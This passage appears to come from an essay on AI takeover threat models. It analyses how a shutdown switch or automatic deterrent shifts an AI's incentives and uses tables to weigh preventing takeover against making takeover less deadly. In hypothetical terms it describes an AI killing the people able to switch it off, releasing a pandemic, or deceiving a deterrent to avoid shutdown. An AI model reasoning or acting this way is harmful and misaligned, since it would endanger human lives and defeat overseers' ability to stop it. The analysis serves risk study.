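An off-switch gives an AI a reason not to attack, but if the AI attacks anyway, the switch also gives it a reason to kill whoever can use it. If thousands of engineers in many countries could each help shut it down, an AI that might otherwise have been able to ignore them might decide that causing a pandemic was safer than trying to find them all.

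Deterrence also changes which AIs attack. An AI that planned to gain power slowly through political influence might give up, because people would have months to notice and switch it off. An AI that could kill most people within days would have less reason to hold back. An off switch would therefore prevent many of the less violent takeovers but few of the most violent ones.

Suppose that without a switch there is a 20% chance of takeover, and that 30% of takeovers kill everyone. The chance of extinction is 6%. Now suppose that a switch makes takeovers twice as deadly, so that 60% of them kill everyone:

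| | No switch | Effective switch | Less effective switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of takeover | 20% | 8% | 12% |
| Chance of extinction | 6% | 4.8% | 7.2% |
| Chance of survival without power | 14% | 3.2% | 4.8% |

The effective switch reduces both risks. The less effective one makes extinction more likely but raises the chance that humans keep power from 80% to 88%. In this example, it is worth having for anyone who sets w below about 0.87.

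The design of a deterrent could reduce the problem. If a few officials have to trigger the destruction of chip factories, an AI gains by killing those officials at the start. If the system goes off automatically when very large numbers of people die, the AI loses its chips by killing people, so harm to humans becomes part of its own conflict cost. But an AI might deceive such a system, and a natural pandemic might set it off.

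### Whether disagreements about deaths should change decisions

Greenblatt thinks that, on typical worldviews, people should not act very differently if they put expected fatalities from a takeover at 25% rather than 90%, or the chance of extinction at 10% rather than 90%. He thinks a takeover that people survived would still disempower them and probably make the long-term future much less good.

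To test this, imagine a 30% chance of takeover and a choice between two projects. The prevention project cuts that chance to 27%. The survival project leaves it unchanged but halves the chance that a takeover kills everyone. The table gives the reduction in expected loss, in percentage points:

| Value of survival without power (w) | If 10% of takeovers kill everyone | If 90% of takeovers kill everyone |
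|---|---|---|
| 0 | Prevention 3, survival 0 | Prevention 3, survival 0 |
| 0.5 | Prevention 1.65, survival 0.75 | Prevention 2.85, survival 6.75 |
| 1 | Prevention 0.3, survival 1.5 | Prevention 2.7, survival 13.5 |

However deadly takeovers are, a person who thinks survival without power is worthless should choose prevention, and a person who thinks it is as good as keeping power should choose the survival project. The choice should depend on how deadly takeovers are only for someone whose view falls between these two. That person should choose prevention if takeovers rarely kill everyone and the survival project if they usually do.

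So Greenblatt's claim holds for people who care mostly about humanity's long-term influence, even across the gap between 10% and 90%. Someone who gives substantial weight to both keeping power and staying alive has more reason to care about the dispute, at least when dividing money between preventing takeovers and making them less deadly.
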